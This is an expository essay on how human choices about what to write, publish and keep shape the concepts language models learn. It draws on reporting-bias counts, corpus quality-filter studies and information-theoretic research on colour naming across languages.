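# Human-written text as a filter on the concepts that language models learn

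## What does it mean to say that human-written text filters what a model learns?

Language models are computer programs that learn to continue text. Most of what they can learn about the world comes from their corpus, a very large body of human writing, and people write about some things far more than about others. A person breathes around twenty thousand times a day but almost never writes about it. Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* reports that "murdered" occurs 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

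A learner that had only printed text, and assumed that events happen in proportion to how often they are mentioned, would conclude that murder is about four times as common as breathing. Current language models do not make this mistake when asked, because their training text also includes physiology textbooks and first-aid manuals that state how often people breathe. But people had reasons to write those too. People write about breathing when it fails, when a singer trains it, or when a novelist wants a character to seem nervous. The text a model learns from therefore describes breathing mostly in the forms that matter to people.

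The claim that text filters what a model learns is meant quite generally. People choose what to name, mention, publish and keep, and these choices (selection by writers, for short) affect what the corpus contains about the world. The choices follow human salience, which is how much people notice a thing and find it worth mentioning. One result is reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. The larger question is whether selection by writers also shapes the concepts that a model forms.

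### Prediction, representations and abstractions

The main training task is next-token prediction. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the preceding tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of one hundredth gives about 4.6. The average error is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows each context in the kind of text it trains on. The error depends only on the text, so training does not directly favor a model that is right where the text is wrong.

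Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares next-token prediction with predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensations and corrects itself when it is wrong. The essay calls the two very close but not exact analogues. If that is right, a language model differs from a person less in its task than in its observables, the variables a learner actually receives, which are words for the model and sensations for the person.

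To make predictions, a model turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations. The pattern of activations that encodes an input is the model's representation of that input. Researchers can read and change these patterns. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes a technique in which researchers record the activations of certain components on one prompt, insert them while the model responds to a second prompt, and observe the effect on the output. Researchers have used this technique to find where a model stores certain facts.

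A Brown University study, covered in Neuroscience News' *How AI “Brain States” Decode Reality*, found that patterns in large models' internal representations separated improbable events from impossible ones with 85% accuracy. When people split evenly over whether something was unlikely or impossible, as with cleaning a floor with a hat, the probability that the researchers drew from the model's internal state tended to split the same way. The news report presents this as a sign that models recover the causal constraints of the physical world from text. The hat example weakens that interpretation, because whether a hat can clean a floor has a definite physical answer. A model that reproduces the even split has, at least in that case, learned something about human judgement.

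An abstraction is a summary that keeps some information about a thing and discards the rest. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet an engineer who wants to know whether its container will burst needs the pressure and little else. Everyday concepts work in a similar way. "Cat" keeps what is common to most cats and drops the position of every hair. (Where the difference does not matter, "concept" and "abstraction" are interchangeable here.)

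The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that many different kinds of mind converge on certain abstractions because of how the world is structured. It has three parts. First, for most physical systems, the information about the system that matters far away from it fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. Second, the concepts that people use every day are summaries of this kind. Third, a wide range of learners, natural or artificial, will arrive at roughly the same concepts. The hypothesis comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Human values concern abstractions such as trees and other people, so it would be much easier to convey those values to a machine that already had the same abstractions.

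Language models seem to provide evidence for the hypothesis, because they work very differently from brains and still seem to end up with concepts that people recognise. The argument from selection is a reason to give this evidence less weight.

### The argument step by step

1. Writers select. Of all that happens or holds, they record what they find worth recording, in words that their language supplies.
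2. The corpus records the selection. It contains the sentences that people wrote and kept, and nothing of what they passed over.
3. Training fits the model to the corpus, because a lower prediction error on that text is the only thing that next-token prediction rewards.
4. A model has limited capacity, and training devotes that capacity to the distinctions that lower the error most.
5. So the model's concepts are the ones that the selection favoured.

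A little notation makes the first three steps exact. Let x be a state of affairs, p(x) the frequency with which it occurs, and S(m | x) the probability that someone who meets it produces the message m. The frequency of m in the corpus is then

p(m) = Σₓ p(x) S(m | x).

The probability that breathing occurs, p(x), is very high, but the chance that someone writes about it is close to zero. Next-token prediction trains the model towards p(m), the probability of the written message, which already multiplies how often something happens by how likely people are to write about it.

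*Generative Emergent Communication* (Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues, 2025) sets out the signalling game from which this notation comes. A sender observes x and sends m, and a receiver tries to reconstruct x from m. Both improve by raising the average of log R(x | m), where R(x | m) is the probability that the receiver assigns to the true x. The receiver therefore learns from a score that depends on x itself. A language model in training has no such score, because its guesses about text are checked only against more text.

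The first three steps are close to a plain description of how corpora and training work. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, and a critic can accept that step and still dispute the conclusion. Suppose a glass slides off the edge of a table in a story. The next sentence probably describes the glass breaking, without mentioning gravity. A model that somehow encodes the fact that unsupported things fall will do better on this passage, and on thousands of others, than a model that doesn't. Selection decides which predictions count towards the error, but the best way of making those predictions may still use things that writers don't mention.

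### Learning about the world or about the people who describe it

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, describes the situation by extending Plato's allegory of the cave. In Plato's version, prisoners chained to face a wall see only the shadows of things outside and take them for reality. Kulveit adds a deeper cave, where GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, is a blind oracle that cannot see even the shadows. It hears the prisoners talking and tries to predict the next syllable.

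Kulveit finds it remarkable how much the oracle still learns about the world outside. His explanation, which the falling glass also suggests, is that a model of that world helps to predict conversations about it. The prisoners also talk about things that cast no shadows, such as dragons and Middle Earth. A person can check such talk against experience, but the oracle has only the talk, so it must often remain unsure whether a speaker is describing the world or making something up. It also has to work out who is speaking and on what occasion, which a person in the room would see. The allegory adds a point that the numbered argument leaves out, which is that the speakers are nearer to the oracle than the world is. Kulveit thinks their styles and habits are in some ways easier for it to learn than the world outside.

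Sergey Levine, a professor at UC Berkeley and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, goes further in his June 2025 essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave*. He suggests that language models may get their abilities by observing the human mind through the text people write and copying its function, in effect a very indirect brain scan. He offers this as an alternative to the idea that the mind might get its abilities from an algorithm similar to next-token prediction. That idea is appealing because scientists prefer simple, powerful theories, and next-token prediction is simple and yields abilities that resemble those of a human mind.

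Levine's evidence is a comparison with video. Models that predict the next frame of a video have to learn how the physical world works from the video itself, and when he wrote, they had produced nothing like the results of next-token prediction on language. He argues that language models skipped this step because people had already turned their experience into mental representations and written down the products. The models copied some of those representations, in his view, without finding the learning algorithm that first produced them. The comparison is suggestive, but video and text differ in other ways too. Video contains far more data per second, and much of it is detail that is hard to predict and of little use, such as the flicker of leaves. Video models might lag for that reason alone, even if text contained no human representations to copy.

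Kulveit and Levine agree about where the data come from but differ over what a model learns from them. Kulveit's oracle learns about some of the reality beyond the speakers, while Levine's model reconstructs the speakers. Taniguchi and colleagues propose something in between, which they call the collective world model. They distinguish the internal model that an agent builds through its own senses and movements from an objective model of the world that belongs to no one. A language model has no body, so it can hardly have built the first kind, and it lacks the access to the world needed to build the second. They argue that many people have already encoded their own models of the world into language, and that a language model decodes the result into a structure resembling society's collective model. This knowledge looks objective because it comes from so many points of view, and the paper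 calls it "pseudo-objective".

This is a theory of how the knowledge gets into the text, and it leaves open how much of the result is due to the world. Pooling many people's accounts tends to cancel what is peculiar to each and keep what they share. People share a world, but they also have similar bodies, needs and interests.

### Two rival conclusions

If the concepts in language models resemble human ones, one conclusion is that models and people share them because the concepts correspond to real structure in the world. On this view, text indirectly conveys the structure of the things people write about. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, which expresses doubts about this view, traces the idea that language mirrors reality as far back as Plato. The best-known recent version is the Platonic representation hypothesis. Quanta Magazine explained in January 2026 that, according to this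 hypothesis, very different models are converging on a shared representation of the world behind their data.

The other conclusion is that models and people share concepts because people chose the data. The concepts would then be goal-relative, meaning that a learner with the same senses in the same world, but with different goals, would not form them or would draw their boundaries differently. For example, "weed" covers plants from many unrelated families, grouped because gardeners and farmers do not want them where they grow. A creature with human eyes but no interest in growing anything would have little reason to group them.

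Compression shows why goals could matter so much. Lossless compression must allow the original file to be recovered exactly, so success doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Lossy compression discards information, so someone has to decide which errors are tolerable. A photograph compressed for the human eye would keep different information from one compressed for a machine that measures ultraviolet light. Every text is a lossy account of what it describes, and its writer chose what to leave out.

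The conclusions don't fully conflict. The world might supply a limited set of good abstractions, and a learner might select among them according to its goals, in which case each side would be partly right. Concepts that begin in human purposes can also come to describe facts about the world. Once people pull up weeds and spray them, knowing that a plant is a weed helps predict what will happen to it. Even a creature with no garden would benefit from learning the concept if it had to predict what happens in one.

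Agreement among language models doesn't show which of the two conclusions is right. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026) reports new work in which a rotation and a change of scale are enough to line up the representations of different language models. But these models train on heavily overlapping human-written text, so we would expect a close match under either conclusion. A more informative comparison would keep the world the same and change who selects the data or what the learner is trying to do.

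### Which part of training the argument concerns

The argument applies most directly to pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text that people wrote. Current models also learn from other sources, and writers' choices about what to write down affect those sources to different degrees.

Images are one such source. The Decoder reports that a team from Meta FAIR and New York University trained models from scratch on text, captioned images, and video, partly because it regards text as a lossy compression of reality. A camera records the wallpaper along with the birthday party, so pictures hold much that no writer would mention. But somebody still decided where to point the camera, and if the picture has a caption, a writer chose its words. To predict an English caption, a model has to sort the picture into the categories of English.

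Machine-written text is also filtered this way, but indirectly, because the model that produces it learned from human writing. Developers add another filter when they choose which outputs to keep for training.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When a proof checker or a software test supplies the score, a distinction can be useful to the model even if no writer has ever drawn it. Most language models begin this phase with representations from pretraining, which human-written text has already filtered. People also choose the tasks and decide what earns a reward, so human goals influence the model directly through the score.

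## How do writers' interests get into a corpus?

Suppose a car skids on a wet road outside a rural American high school and hits a tree, but the driver is unhurt. Before a language model can learn anything from this crash, somebody has to notice it, decide to mention it and choose which details to give. The account then has to appear online, or in print and then be digitized, somewhere a crawler (a program that downloads web pages automatically) will find it. Finally, it must pass the filters that developers run over crawled text before training.

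Some information is lost at every stage between an event and a corpus, and whatever remains takes up a larger share of the record. When a car hits a tree outside a school, nobody notices how many leaves the tree lost or has a reason to mention the hundreds of cars that passed safely that morning. A student who tells the story will include the tree and the lucky escape, but not the fact that the car had four wheels. Most such stories never get beyond conversation. If this one reaches the school newspaper, it may appear only in print or on a site that the crawler misses. Even if it is crawled, a filter may reject it because it is written like a school newspaper article. A celebrity's crash on the same road would pass most of these stages easily, and hundreds of sites would repeat the story.

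The notation from the previous section needs one more term to cover this. S(m | x) was the probability that someone who meets x produces the message m. Let K(m) be the probability that m, once written, survives publication, digitisation, crawling and filtering. The frequency of m in the finished corpus is then proportional to

K(m) Σₓ p(x) S(m | x).

The effects of preferences at separate stages multiply, so mild preferences can have a large combined effect. If crashes were twice as likely as safe journeys to pass each of seven stages, the corpus would overstate the ratio of crashes to safe journeys by a factor of 2⁷, or 128.

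### Why people leave out the obvious

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that conversation depends on cooperation. Speakers follow a few unspoken maxims, and listeners interpret what they say on the assumption that they do. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers give as much information as the occasion requires and no more. Gordon and Van Durme give the example of "I paid for the book and then I owned it", which nobody says because any listener can infer the second half from the first.

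Under the maxim of relevance, speakers should keep to what matters for the conversation. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, apply this to photo captions. Someone who knows that a picture of a dog and a cat is meant to show off a newly adopted cat will write about the cat. Someone captioning a picture of a group of cats will rarely count them, because few readers care whether there are exactly six.

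Writers leave out what the reader already knows (quantity), and also what the reader doesn't know but has no use for (relevance). A scratch on the left bicep may be less common than pregnancy, as Gordon and Van Durme point out, but it usually matters too little for anyone to report. People also repeat unsurprising facts about things they value. A report of a forest fire in California will cover the homes destroyed and the people hurt, but will probably not mention the chipmunks.

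How often people mention something depends on more than how rare it is, so a learner can't undo the bias just by inverting the counts. In the web text that Gordon and Van Durme used, brown hair comes up 594,997 times and red hair 382,989 times. Brown leads by much less than it does in the population. To recover the true proportions, a learner would have to know how much people care about each hair colour.

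The omission is not complete, because text can imply obvious facts that speakers take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least daily, and "The tree had no branches" would be pointless to say if most trees had none. Gordon and Van Durme suggested that software could learn common sense by searching for such constructions. But they also thought that people never state some basic knowledge, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once, because they are born with it or learn it before they can talk.

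### Counts from a trillion words

The text in which "murdered" appears more often than "breathed" has many similar distortions. Nearly everyone has both eyes and a spleen, but phrases like "her eyes" occur about 390 times as often as phrases like "her spleen" (18,455,030 against 47,216). "Hugged" occurs 610,040 times and "blinked" only 390,692 times, although people blink thousands of times a day. "Was late" is about 15 times as common as "was on time". "Won the race" is more than six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners.

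For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme could compare the text with official statistics. The last column below gives their count of mentions divided by their count of crashes.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column is useful only for comparing the rows, because the web text describes crashes from many years and countries, while the statistics cover one year in one country. By that comparison, a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash.

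A larger corpus wouldn't fix this. Random errors tend to cancel out as a sample grows, but writers' omissions mostly skew the counts in the same direction. Planes account for about 23% of the crash mentions in the table but only 0.002% of the crashes. If the same kinds of writers produced a hundred times as much text, the random error in that 23% would be about ten times smaller, but the figure would still be about 23%. More text brings the counts closer to the frequency of the message, p(m), but not to the frequency of the event, p(x).

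Kamath and colleagues found the same thing in captioned images. They searched several collections for words that express position, number, negation or time, then checked samples by hand to see whether the words described the picture. In LAION-2B, which has about two billion captioned images from the web, an estimated 0.1% of captions contain usable spatial language such as "left of", and 1.7% contain a usable count. The figures are 3.7% and 10.4% in COCO, a far smaller collection whose captions come from people whom researchers asked to describe pictures. The writers' task mattered more to these percentages than the size of the collection.

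### Adjectives mark the unusual

Gordon and Van Durme picked striking examples to prove that the distortion exists, but they didn't try to measure how widespread it is, which would require real-world frequencies for many things. *Language selectively encodes atypical features of the world* tests one form of the distortion more systematically, by checking whether people mention unusual features, such as the purple of a purple carrot, more often than usual ones. Bergey describes this research, done with Benjamin Morris and Dan Yurovsky, in detail in *Remarkable Features* (2023).

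The researchers used recordings of 64 Chicago-area children at home with their parents and a collection of informal British conversations between adults. The children were recorded every four months between the ages of 14 and 58 months. Software picked out adjectives and the nouns they modified. The researchers kept only pairs in which both words were concrete, such as "green fish", because it's hard to say how typical a "good job" is. Online workers answered questions like "How common is it for a cow to be a brown cow?" on a seven-point scale from "never" to "always". The researchers collected about 32,000 usable ratings and had 4,779 pairs to analyse after dropping those that made no sense to raters.

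Parents' descriptions averaged 0.85 points below the scale's midpoint of "about half the time", close to "sometimes", and adults talking to other adults averaged 0.93 points below it. Parents of the youngest children mentioned typical features, such as carrots being orange, somewhat more often, but even at 14 months most of what they described was atypical. The children's own descriptions also tended to be atypical, although the youngest produced few pairs.

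An average below the midpoint doesn't prove that speakers avoid typical features. No single colour belongs to most cars, so any truthful colour word for a car would get a low rating, even from a speaker who chose features at random. Laboratory experiments that Bergey cites give stronger evidence because the experimenters control what the speaker sees. People almost always say "blue banana" when the banana is blue, and almost never say "yellow banana" when it is yellow.

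The team also tested whether language models could recover typicality from text. Word2vec, a simple model, represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers measured how similar the two lists were for each adjective-noun pair. BERT, a larger model from 2018, fills gaps in text, so they had it estimate the probability of various adjectives in "____ apple". They asked GPT-3, a much larger model, the question that the human raters had answered.

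The table gives each model's correlation with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It also gives results from a simpler test on 109 nouns, each paired with one typical and one atypical adjective. A model passed on a noun if it scored the typical adjective higher, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Model | Training text | Correlation with ratings | Nouns passed, of 109 |
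|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Parents' speech to children | 0.05 | 49 (45%) |
| word2vec | Wikipedia | 0.34 | 84 (77%) |
| BERT | Books and Wikipedia | 0.15 | 66 (61%) |
| GPT-3 | Web pages, books and Wikipedia | 0.57 | 96 (88%) |

Bergey concludes that the emphasis on atypical features doesn't necessarily stop a much larger model from learning what is typical. That seems right for GPT-3, but the comparison with BERT changes both the size of the model and the form of the question. BERT had to estimate how likely a phrase was. If people rarely write "yellow banana", a low probability for that phrase is a good prediction about text, even though most bananas are yellow. GPT-3 answered a question about the world and could draw on anything it had learned about the subject.

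### From conversation to the web

Nearly all of the talk in Bergey's recordings would have been lost, as most speech is, if researchers hadn't recorded it. The speech that does reach the web is an unusual sample. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, in 12 training corpora. Transcripts of natural conversation in this variety are scarce online, but song lyrics are easy to find. In one web corpus, nearly 15% of the documents that a classifier had labeled as African American Language overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on such text learns how a community talks partly from performances.

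Publication also depends on who has the time, the position and the inclination to write. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card et al., 2022) reviews the sources that developers usually treat as good text. Relatively few people write most of Wikipedia, and its editors are disproportionately male and urban. Of the ten people whom English Wikipedia mentions most, seven are US presidents, two are prominent figures in Christianity, and the only woman is Queen Victoria. The paper also examines OpenWebText, a corpus of pages linked from popular Reddit posts. One percent of its sites supply 75% of its documents, and the largest suppliers are British and American news outlets.

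Records of the past have the same problem. Cyc, a hand-built database of common knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people it contained from that period were.

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers discard most of it. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) cut 1.6 trillion tokens to 200 billion by applying cleaning rules and removing duplicates. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) similarly reports that 13% of a crawl remained after one standard set of rules. Much of the discarded material is repeated boilerplate such as privacy policies, so less information is lost than these figures suggest. Removing duplicates also reduces one kind of amplification, since a hundred exact copies of a celebrity story become one.

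### Filtering for quality

After basic cleaning, many developers score each page for "quality" and keep the pages with high scores. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to tell Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit apart from random web pages. Pages scored higher the more they resembled the first group.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high school newspapers. Compared with opinion pieces about food, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Words such as "I" and "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points, and doubling the article's length raised the score by 9 points.

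With other factors held equal, a newspaper from a school in a wholly rural county also scored about 7 points lower than one in a wholly urban county. Scores were higher where more adults had degrees and homes cost more, though doubling the median home value added only about 1 point. Together, the school and neighbourhood factors explained about 14% of the variation in scores between newspapers. The effect on any one school is modest, but the filter applies the same bias to every page it scores.

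The filter's scores had little to do with other measures of quality. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored about as well as articles from reliable ones. On essays from an English-language exam, the question the candidate answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. In the notation above, K depended on the message m, but very little on whether m was a true report of x.

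Wettig and colleagues examined two filters newer than OpenAI's, which dates from 2020, by sorting web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. To build FineWeb-Edu, developers had a large language model rate pages for educational value and trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. The DCLM filter selects pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Both filters increased the share of science, health, history and politics, and of formats such as tutorials and academic writing. FineWeb-Edu changed the mix of topics more, while DCLM kept far more pages about entertainment and games. According to *CuraWeb* (2026), science and health together make up almost 37% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu.

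Part of a quality filter's benefit comes from this change of subject matter. Wettig and colleagues trained small models on pages that matched a filter's mix of topics and formats but were otherwise chosen at random. This recovered 84% of the average improvement on nine tests for FineWeb-Edu but only 35% for DCLM, so DCLM's advantage depends more on which pages it picks within each category.

The best mix also depended on the test. Pages about science and history helped with MMLU, a set of exam questions, while pages about hobbies, homes and fashion helped with HellaSwag, in which models must find sensible continuations of everyday situations. Filtering with FineWeb-Edu raised the MMLU score from 30.3 to 34.3 and lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5 to 56.0. Developers who choose a filter by its exam results may therefore discard some of the little that writers recorded about ordinary life.

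Style affects the newer filters as well. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a five-point scale, and 6 or 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. Filters can also pick up accidental features of the texts their developers choose as examples of good writing. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a filter that gave better scores to shorter texts, while Gururangan and colleagues found that GPT-3's filter gave better scores to longer ones.

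These preferences affect which people's writing survives. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. They estimate that African American Language appears in 0.18% of documents in a lightly filtered corpus and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. These estimates are rough, because human readers found no features of African American Language in many of the documents a classifier had picked out.

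Lists of forbidden words have a similar effect. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged as harmful. A widely used list of sexual vocabulary accounted for 77% of the flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read. The researchers deliberately included many cases on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure could differ for ordinary web text.

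### Everyone's interests and some people's

Almost nobody writes about blinking, whatever their background. But the high scores for election coverage and the low scores for rural newspapers come from the habits of the people who write most of the reference texts and the developers who chose those texts. One way to tell interests that most people share from those of a particular group is to change the writers and see whether the pattern persists.

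Chicago parents, their children and British adults all prefer to mention atypical features. They were all speaking English, which weakens the evidence that the habit is universal, although Grice's reasoning should hold in any language. Kamath and colleagues found that adding translated captions from other languages to the training data didn't improve a model's performance on their tests of spatial language, counting, negation and time. The evidence is indirect, but writers in those languages probably leave out much the same things.

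The mix of topics changes more easily. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) compares Romanian and English web text and finds that the Romanian text has less about science, mathematics and technology and more about business and food. Romanian scientists may publish in English, so this needn't mean that Romanians care less about science.

Developers can detect one group's influence by comparing corpora that different groups wrote, and reduce it by adding text from other groups or loosening a filter. These methods don't work for interests that everyone shares, because those leave the same gaps in every corpus. Text without those gaps has to come from people who are writing for some other purpose. Annotators captioning a photograph can see how many cats are in it, for example, but they need a reason to write the number down. Kamath and colleagues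 compared captions for the same COCO photographs and found two to three times as many counts and spatial relations when the instructions asked for more detail.

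## Do the words themselves follow the world or people's needs?

A writer who decides to mention something describes it mostly in words that existed before the writer was born. English distinguishes "hand" from "arm" and "wood" from "tree", while some other languages use one word for each pair. Someone who writes "she hurt her hand" in English records a distinction that a speaker of a language with one word for hand and arm might leave out without deciding to.

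A vocabulary is a set of abstractions that exists before anyone trains a model. If words mostly follow divisions in the world, a model can learn those divisions from text even though writers are selective about what they mention. If words mostly follow people's needs, human interests shape the corpus twice, through which words exist and how often writers use them.

### Simplicity against accuracy

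Much recent research on this question starts from the idea of efficient communication, which is that vocabularies tend to be good compromises between simplicity and accuracy. More words leave listeners with less to guess but make a language harder to learn, and nobody could learn a word for every shade and shape. A vague word does more harm when people need it every day than when they need it once a year, so accuracy for each meaning is weighted by the probability that a speaker will want to express it. These probabilities are called the need distribution.

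People's needs can move the boundary between two words. Suppose three shades, A, B and C, lie in a row, one unit apart, and a language has only two words for them, so one word must cover two neighbouring shades. If people talk about A and B 45% of the time each and about C 10% of the time, the best boundary is between A and B. The average squared distance from each shade to the weighted center of its category is then 0.08, compared with 0.23 for a boundary between B and C. If people talk mostly about B and C instead, the best boundary is between those two, even though the shades are the same.

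A study of 1,995 languages from 193 families found evidence of the same compromise in how people extend old words to new things. *Why do both birds and planes have wings* (2026), a press release from Pompeu Fabra University, reports that new words tend to appear where reusing an old one would cause confusion. People can use "wing" for both birds and planes because listeners rarely confuse the two.

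Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, gave the account an exact form. They used the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping what it reveals about something else. In their model, a speaker's meaning m is a spread of belief over the things u that the speaker might have in mind. Someone who has just seen a blue chip, for example, gives high probability to that blue and some probability to similar blues. The need distribution p(m) gives the probability of each meaning, and q(w | m) is the probability that the speaker uses the word w to express m. An efficient vocabulary is a choice of q that minimises

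F = I(M; W) − β I(W; U).

The capital letters stand for the meaning, the word and the thing as random variables.

- I(M; W) is the complexity of the vocabulary, or how many bits of information the word carries about the speaker's meaning. It equals Σ p(m) q(w | m) log₂ [q(w | m) / q(w)], summed over all meanings and words, where q(w) is how often speakers use w overall. If one word covers everything, the complexity is zero.
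- I(W; U) is the accuracy, or how many bits the word gives the listener about the thing. Raising it is equivalent to lowering the average mismatch between the speaker's belief and the belief that an ideal listener forms on hearing the word.
- β sets how much accuracy is worth relative to complexity. At β = 1 a single word for everything is optimal, and as β grows without limit, the optimum approaches a separate word for every meaning.

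The best vocabulary therefore depends on how often people need each meaning and on how much the meanings overlap. The overlap could reflect the structure of the world. For colour, however, the researchers took the overlap from a standard map of human colour perception, in which nearby points look alike to people. This map describes human vision as well as light, so colour words that follow it follow the world as people see it. An animal with different receptors in its eyes would need a different map.

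### How close colour words come to the optimum

Zaslavsky and colleagues tested the model on the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from nonindustrialised societies named 330 coloured chips. They added data from English and left some languages out of the statistics because too few speakers had named each chip. The table below gives the average efficiency loss and mismatch for their model and for an older one that measured complexity by counting colour words. Efficiency loss is how far real languages fall short of the optimum under each model. Mismatch is how much real speakers' naming of the chips differs from the optimal vocabulary's, from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated).

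| Model | Need distribution | Efficiency loss | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | Estimated from naming data | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Information bottleneck | Every chip equally needed | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Older model | Estimated from naming data | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Older model | Every chip equally needed | 0.95 | 0.65 |

If the model assigns equal need to every chip, real languages still come fairly close to the optimum, so perception alone seems to explain a good deal. But the mismatch more than doubles, so need appears to affect where the categories lie more than how efficient the vocabulary is overall.

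These results would mean little if almost any sensible set of colour words came close to the optimum. To check, the researchers made 39 artificial variants of each language by shifting all its categories around the circle of hues. In 93% of languages the real vocabulary did better than every variant, and in the rest it did better than most.

The fit isn't perfect. The model predicts that a language with very few colour words should have a prominent one for yellow, but real languages at that stage have words for black, white and red. Another limitation is that the researchers estimated the need distribution from the naming data. To guard against circularity, they tested the estimate on languages they had left out of it. It worked for those languages too, but this doesn't prove that people talk about the colours at the estimated rates.

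The account also needs a process that could produce efficient vocabularies, because nobody designs a vocabulary to minimise F. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, simulated one with neural networks. The networks learned colour words from earlier networks and used them to communicate. Their vocabularies became efficient and similar to human ones. Neither learning nor communication alone produced this result as clearly.

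Some colour categories may come from perception, before language has any influence. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* cites findings that infants who can't yet talk pay more attention to a colour change that crosses a category border than to one within a category. It also notes that several animal species respond to colours in categories, but that researchers failed to find this in some primates, including baboons.

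### What people need colour words for

Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017), in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, looked for evidence of need outside the vocabulary. They first measured how well each language communicates each colour. A speaker names a chip, and a listener has to work out which chip the speaker meant. The measure is the listener's average surprise,

S(c) = Σ P(w | c) log₂ [1 / P(c | w)],

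summed over the words w that people use for chip c. A low value means that the words for that chip narrow down the choice well. In all 110 languages of the World Color Survey, and in three more that the researchers studied themselves, people communicated warm colours such as red and yellow more precisely than cool colours such as blue and green.

The researchers then compared the colours of objects and backgrounds in 20,000 photographs. Objects tended to have warm colours and backgrounds cool ones. The more often a colour belonged to an object, the better people communicated it, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.57 in the three languages. Gibson and colleagues conclude that colour words are more precise where people have more to talk about.

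But the photographs came from a collection that Microsoft assembled to show salient objects, so the warm colours might partly reflect what people like to photograph. The researchers found a similar pattern in objects that matter to other primates, such as fruit, so photographers' preferences are less likely to be the whole explanation. They also acknowledge that the causation could be reversed, since fruit may have evolved warm colours because primates notice them.

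Their comparison between cultures gives more direct evidence of need. Average surprise across 80 colour chips was 4.88 bits for the Tsimane', who farm, hunt and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, and 3.80 bits for English speakers in the United States. A colour word therefore left a Tsimane' listener about as uncertain as if 29 chips were equally likely, compared with 14 for an English-speaking listener. The researchers also showed people pairs of objects that differed only in colour, such as a green and a yellow banana, or a red and a yellow cup. Tsimane' speakers mentioned colour much less than English speakers did, but they mentioned it more for manufactured objects than for natural ones. In everyday life, two plastic cups may differ only in colour, unlike a ripe and an unripe banana.

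If needs differ between cultures, a single need distribution for all languages is too simple. In *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021) estimated a separate one for each of 130 languages, using people's choices of the best example of each colour word, such as the reddest red. If people needed all reds equally, the best example should lie in the middle of the red category. If it lies closer to orange, speakers probably talk more about orangish reds. For each language, the researchers worked out the most even need distribution that could have produced the best examples people chose.

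On average across languages, the estimated need for the most needed colours, such as bright yellows and reds, was 36 times that for the least needed, such as some browns and blue-green pastels. The most needed colours also tended to be those of ripe fruit eaten by primates with colour vision like ours. The estimates used only the best examples, so the researchers could test them on the other part of the survey, where people had named every chip. For 84% of the 110 languages tested, the estimated needs predicted how people named the chips significantly better than equal needs did. The estimates weren't fitted to the naming data they predicted, but nobody counted how often speakers of these languages talk about each colour.

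Needs also varied a great deal between languages. Speakers' needs in a typical language differed from the average across languages nearly as much as that average differed from equal need for all colors (9.9 against 11.2 on a scale of perceptual distance). Speakers of Waorani in Ecuador seemed to need to talk about whites and medium blues more than most people do, and speakers of Martu-Wangka in Australia seemed to need to talk about pinks and light greens more. Needs were 8.4% more similar between languages from the same type of ecological region, while belonging to the same language family made no detectable difference. Local surroundings seem to explain part of what people need to talk about, so words that follow people's needs may still follow the world indirectly.

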